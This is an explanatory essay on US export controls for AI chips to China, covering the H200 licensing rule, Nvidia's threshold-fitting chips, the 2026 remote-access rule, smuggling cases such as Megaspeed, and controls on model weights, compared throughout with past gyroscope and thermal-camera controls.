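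In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, if the US government received 25 per cent. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score less than 21,000 and whose memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

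- its shipments to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers
- the sales will not delay American orders
- the buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples of every shipment

The rule names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies. By AMD's published figures, that chip scores about 20,900 and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Officials therefore seem to have set the limits to fit products already on sale, as they did with the 111,000-pixel limit for thermal cameras.

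The government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the legal doubts, which are that the export control statute forbids fees connected with licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chip companies have little reason to sue, because even if they won, they could lose their licences. The MTCR guidelines, which list what officials should weigh before approving a gyroscope export, do not mention payment.

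The newest rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It adds licence requirements for five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, and for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Position in December 2026 |
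|---|---|
| In China, chips up to the H200's class | licence, decided case by case |
| In China, faster chips | licence, presumption of refusal |
| Chinese-owned company in another country | licence, presumption of refusal |
| In Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | licence, unless the company is American |
| In other countries on the American lists of concern | licence |
| Data centre anywhere that rents more than a set amount to Chinese companies | licence, decided case by case |
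| In most allied countries | generally no licence |

One of the "lists of concern" is the group of countries that the United States singled out over missile technology. Exporting a chip to a Gulf state can therefore require a licence because American officials once worried about that state's missiles.

### Chips made to fit

Nvidia responded to each rule with a chip that just escaped it.

| Chip | What Nvidia changed | What happened next |
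|---|---|---|
| A800, H800 (2022) | cut link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600 | controlled from late 2023 |
| H20 (2023) | cut the score to about 2,370, below the limit of 2,400 | licence required in spring 2025, sales approved that summer |
| L2 (2023) | cut the score to about 1,540, below the limit of 1,600 | small part of the market |
| B30, B40 (2025) | newer design, with graphics memory in place of restricted high-bandwidth memory | China effectively blacklisted the B40 |

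The H20 shows that a single score can miss much of what makes a chip useful. Nvidia removed computing cores but kept fast memory. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 was better at that work than its score suggests. The Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for running models rather than training them. Drift limits have a similar gap because they don't account for the help of satellite fixes. The Bureau has partly corrected the chip rules by controlling high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and adding memory speed to its January 2026 test.

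Nvidia broke no rule by selling these chips, just as the 2008 thermal camera makers sold what the limits allowed. But a camera maker who wanted to escape the pixel limit had to give the customer a poorer picture, while buyers of the H800 could recover part of the loss with better software. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for the model it released in December 2024 by arranging the work so that its H800s exchanged less data.

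### Sensors and chips side by side

The table's entries for gyroscopes cover the precise kind that the MTCR controls. Several entries are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| | Precise gyroscopes | Uncooled infrared detectors | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | dozens of companies in many countries | about 20 in 2012, with more in China since | a handful of designers; one Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips |
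| Difficulty of making | precision workshops and scarce skill | an older type of chip factory | the most advanced factories, with machines that very few companies supply |
| Quantity a buyer needs | three per missile | one per camera | one per drone, about eight to run a large model, tens of thousands to train a leading one |
| Useful life | decades | ten years or more | about four to six years |
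| Civilian demand | steady, mostly for aircraft, ships and surveying | large, from firefighting to cars | nearly all of the output |
| Substitutes | satellite fixes, camera matching | Chinese detectors, or a daylight camera by day | Chinese chips, more of the older chips, rented chips |
| Remote use | impossible | impossible | routine |

American law also reaches further for chips than it did for sensors. The Bureau claims authority over advanced chips made abroad if their manufacturers used American technology or equipment, as practically all do. It can restrict a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, but it had no such power over the French detectors that went into Chinese cameras. The need for unwritten skill, which slowed Soviet bearing production, also protects the lead of the top chip factories, since a factory with the right machines can still take years to produce enough working chips.

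How much a delay matters depends partly on how long the product stays useful. The gyroscopes that Iraq bought came from submarine missiles designed in the 1970s and could still have guided a missile in 1995. An AI chip that reaches a forbidden buyer today will probably be uneconomic by the early 2030s, so buyers must keep replacing their stock and sellers get repeated chances to refuse. Rapid progress also makes the thresholds less effective, because developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability. A chip that was too weak to train a leading model in 2022 may now be good enough to train an equally capable one.

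### How many chips does it take?

A missile needs three gyroscopes however long it takes to build, but training a model takes a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the number of chips determines how long it takes. The Diffusion Rule set its threshold for a leading model at 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 reaches 40 per cent of its rated speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, it completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One chip would take about 2.9 million days to do the whole job, so a company would need about 32,500 chips to finish in 90 days.

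| Chips or gyroscopes obtained | Time to train a model with 10²⁶ operations | Missiles equipped, at three gyroscopes each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 years | 166 |
| 4,600 | 21 months | 1,533 |
| 32,500 | 3 months | 10,833 |
| 100,000 | 1 month | 33,333 |

Five hundred smuggled gyroscopes are enough to supply a missile force, but 500 smuggled H100s add very little to a rival's ability to train a leading model. The same 500 chips could equip 500 drones, though, if the drones had enough power and cooling for them. A control that lets a few hundred parts through does little against a weapon that needs only one.

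Running a finished model also takes few chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold the model, and 500 chips could run about 60 copies. Small-scale smuggling therefore matters a good deal to an army or spy agency that wants to use a published model privately.

The figure of 32,500 depends on its assumptions. Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve it and newer chips reduce it further, but developers have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train their largest models, which raises it. Smaller runs can still produce strong models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its December 2024 model took about two months on 2,048 H800s, which is fewer chips than a single smuggling ring has handled. That count leaves out earlier experiments.

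The November 2026 rule takes quantity into account, which sensor controls rarely do. It covers a data centre once the chips serving Chinese companies have a combined score above 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. At the rate above, 760 chips would need more than ten years for 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is low enough to prevent the rental of the chips needed for a leading model. It would also have covered a training run the size of DeepSeek's, which used H800s with a combined score of about 32 million.

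The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a provider can't avoid it by dividing them among several buildings on one network. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. That would be useless for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running models, which splits easily into separate jobs.

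### What the rental rule asks of providers

Until November 2026, American rules let Chinese companies rent a good deal of computing power on chips in other countries. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were doing so in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

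Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will serve Chinese companies above the limit. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or risk being cut off from future chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products for online shoppers and videos for social media users. The Bureau considers these harmless, but they run on the same chips as other AI work, so a provider will have to know what its customers are computing.

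The usual allowance for a small share of American parts does not apply. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision, like the rule that once made an airliner a military item because of three small gyroscopes. The provision gives foreign cloud companies a similar reason to avoid American parts, although they have far fewer alternatives than buyers of gyroscopes had. The firm also calls the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The public can comment until January.

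### Megaspeed and the Texas shipments

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the same hearing that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations analysis. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says that no company can stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He lists new measures, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and the Fleet Intelligence tracking software.

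Senators concentrated on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. McGuire recounts its history, drawing on The New York Times. Three weeks after the October 2023 rules came out, a newly registered Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from China's Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because it was formally a Singapore company.

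Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire thinks some may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted. Sellers needed no licence to supply Aivres either, because the chip controls don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States. GAO's fake company used the same gap in 2008 to buy a missile gyroscope with a credit card.

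Nobody has proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Huang says he did not believe it was doing so and that Nvidia is investigating. He did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received, which McGuire considers the most important question. At about $35,000 each, a billion dollars buys nearly 29,000 chips, almost enough for the 90-day training run in the example. If the suspicion is even partly right, the quantity argument is not very reassuring, because a well-financed company could have obtained tens of thousands of chips through what looked like ordinary purchases.

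Smaller smuggling rings also move useful numbers of chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. People in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. At $35,000 each, that is about 4,600 chips, which corresponds to the second row of the training table and is more than twice the number DeepSeek reported using for its final training run.

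### What Chinese companies make for themselves

Published data on Chinese chip output are poor. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm, that domestic chips would reach 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Market share is a weak guide to the chips' performance or quantity, and Beijing has been keeping American chips out, which would raise the domestic share even if Chinese factories made no more than before.

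The H200 sales show this. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but then stopped shipping them. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Some 600,000 more, enough for 18 leading training runs at once by the arithmetic above, were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese companies wanted the computing power, but Beijing was holding it back to reduce their dependence on American technology.

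Export controls may encourage foreign rivals, but they don't seem to be the main cause of China's effort to replace American chips. Beijing continued that effort even after Washington allowed sales of the H200, much as Dali kept working on its own infrared detector while it could buy French ones. China had also adopted its national plan for a leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American chip controls. The controls may still have made Beijing more determined, since by 2026 its planners had seen Washington ban, allow, tax and reconsider the same family of products.

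Chinese chip factories have depended on foreign machines, as the Soviet bearing industry once did. Chinese buyers took 70 per cent of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), which argues for tighter controls. ASML legally shipped these machines, which print circuits with deep ultraviolet light, and Chinese companies then upgraded them to make chips that had previously required more advanced machines, which China cannot buy. American exports of chip-making equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

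Lithography machines may matter more to China's chipmakers than French detectors did to its camera makers, because the machines keep making chips for years. The MATCH Act, one of three bills that McGuire expects Congress to pass by the end of 2026, would ban exports of all ASML's immersion machines to China. As with the American reversal on grinding machines in 1972, the argument will be about whether the buyer already has enough machines or can make its own.

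China does not yet seem able to do without foreign suppliers. In trade talks it pressed Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which some experts regard as the main obstacle to mass-producing chips like Huawei's Ascend. Huawei has also reportedly used other design firms to have Ascend chips made at TSMC, in breach of American rules. Neither effort would make much sense if Chinese factories could supply the memory and the chips.

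By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best that American companies offered the public. This gap is a poor measure of the controls' effect, though critics cite it as proof that they failed. It reflects H800s that Chinese companies bought legally, chips they stockpiled or rented abroad, and methods that American researchers had published. It also leaves out stronger models that some American laboratories have not released. A shortage of chips would first limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run at once, but no reliable public count of either exists.

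### Model files, data and know-how

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Diffusion Rule created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes. The entry never had much chance of working as a border control, because a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, or would fit on a disk the size of a matchbox.

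Officials can check a gyroscope against a drift limit by measuring it on a turntable, but they could not have checked a model against the 10²⁶ limit by examining its file, which does not show how many operations were used to train it. They would have had to rely on the developer's records. As training methods improve, later models of the same ability would also have fallen below the limit.

Some general export control rules still apply to AI, according to SIPRI's 2026 analysis. A model, data set or algorithm can count as software or as technology, the legal term for technical know-how. Software is controlled if it is specially designed or modified for a listed item, and technology is controlled if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. Ordinary learning algorithms almost never meet these tests, because people use them for many purposes. The usual exemption for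 published material also applies.

Training data can come closer to being controlled. Raw pictures are not specific to any weapon, but sorting and labelling them for a purpose leaves evidence of that purpose. A general program that recognises vehicles would not be controlled, but a set of labelled thermal images of tanks that an arms company commissioned for a listed missile probably would be. SIPRI points out that arms producers often collect and label their own data, which makes such cases easier to classify. If an army adapts an off-the-shelf model itself, the exporter has no such evidence.

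End-use controls can also cover models and data meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Neither Russia nor China is under a UN arms embargo, so the military-use condition applies to them only where national rules extend it beyond UN embargoes. Customs officers do not see electronic transfers, so authorities enforce the controls afterwards, through audits and digital forensics. Some researchers do not realise that emailing a model to a colleague abroad can be an export.

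A RAND report on export controls for AI and uncrewed aircraft discusses a related idea for drones, according to Pascal in *RAND’s message is bracing*, a newsletter summary that ChatGPT wrote. The computers in autonomous drones fall below the chip thresholds, so RAND considers controlling specialised military training data instead. Recordings of drones flying under jamming or evading fire have few civilian uses. According to the summary, RAND treats this idea as speculative, because officials would first have to define military data and then find a way to recognise a model trained on it. Ukraine and Russia also collect such data every day, and export controls cannot stop an army from recording its own operations.

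People who think models will escape border controls are therefore largely right about published models and general know-how. Their argument is weaker for unpublished weights, which a company can protect with ordinary security, like any other trade secret. The risk to those weights is theft, which export licences are not designed to prevent.

### A regime for chips?

Some people see the chip rules as the beginning of a non-proliferation regime like the one for nuclear material. The physical facts support this comparison. Training a leading model takes many chips from few suppliers, and 32,500 H100s draw about 23 megawatts before cooling, so a government that agreed to inspections could not easily hide the chips. McGuire wants investigators to establish exactly how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia, which is close to how nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The Diffusion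 Rule was the closest legal equivalent to such a regime. It had favoured partners, ceilings for everyone else and approved sites, but it was one country's rule, and it failed partly because American allies and partners objected to where it placed them.

SIPRI suggests adding Wassenaar entries for particular sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make related models and data easier to classify. Governments could then apply the same definitions, and exporters would know which rules applied. But any Wassenaar entry needs Russia's consent, and Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, is not a member. The European Union and Britain have already put advanced computing chips on their own lists without waiting for Russia's consent. For hardware, a coalition of the few governments that host the suppliers looks more useful than a broad agreement.

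The MTCR pattern is closer to what the United States already does. US chip rules for China presume refusal for the fastest chips and review slower ones case by case, as the MTCR does with complete missiles and their lesser parts. But the MTCR kept its 500-kilogram threshold for decades, while the United States raised its chip threshold for China, the country the rules were written to restrain, from a score of 4,800 to 21,000 in a little over three years. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, which would at least set the threshold by law instead of negotiation.

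Others expect controls on AI chips to have the same result as those on thermal cameras. According to Pascal, RAND warns that excessive controls can speed up the development of foreign substitutes and send allies to Chinese suppliers. Huang argues on commercial grounds in his testimony that the United States is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. The infrared record supports part of this, but the Chinese camera makers started with French parts that the United States could not withhold. The equivalent inputs for AI chips are lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which come from a few companies in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States, whose governments have restricted at least some of the trade.

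The history of AI chip controls would start to resemble that of sensor controls if Chinese AI chips went on sale abroad in quantity, as Chinese thermal cameras had in Birmingham and Las Vegas by 2008. Evidently with this in mind, the Bureau warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips would break American export law, saying that Huawei had developed them in violation of it. A warning like that can keep a bank or an airline from buying the chips. It will have less effect on a government that American rules have left without enough Nvidia chips, and in November 2026 five more countries began to need a licence.
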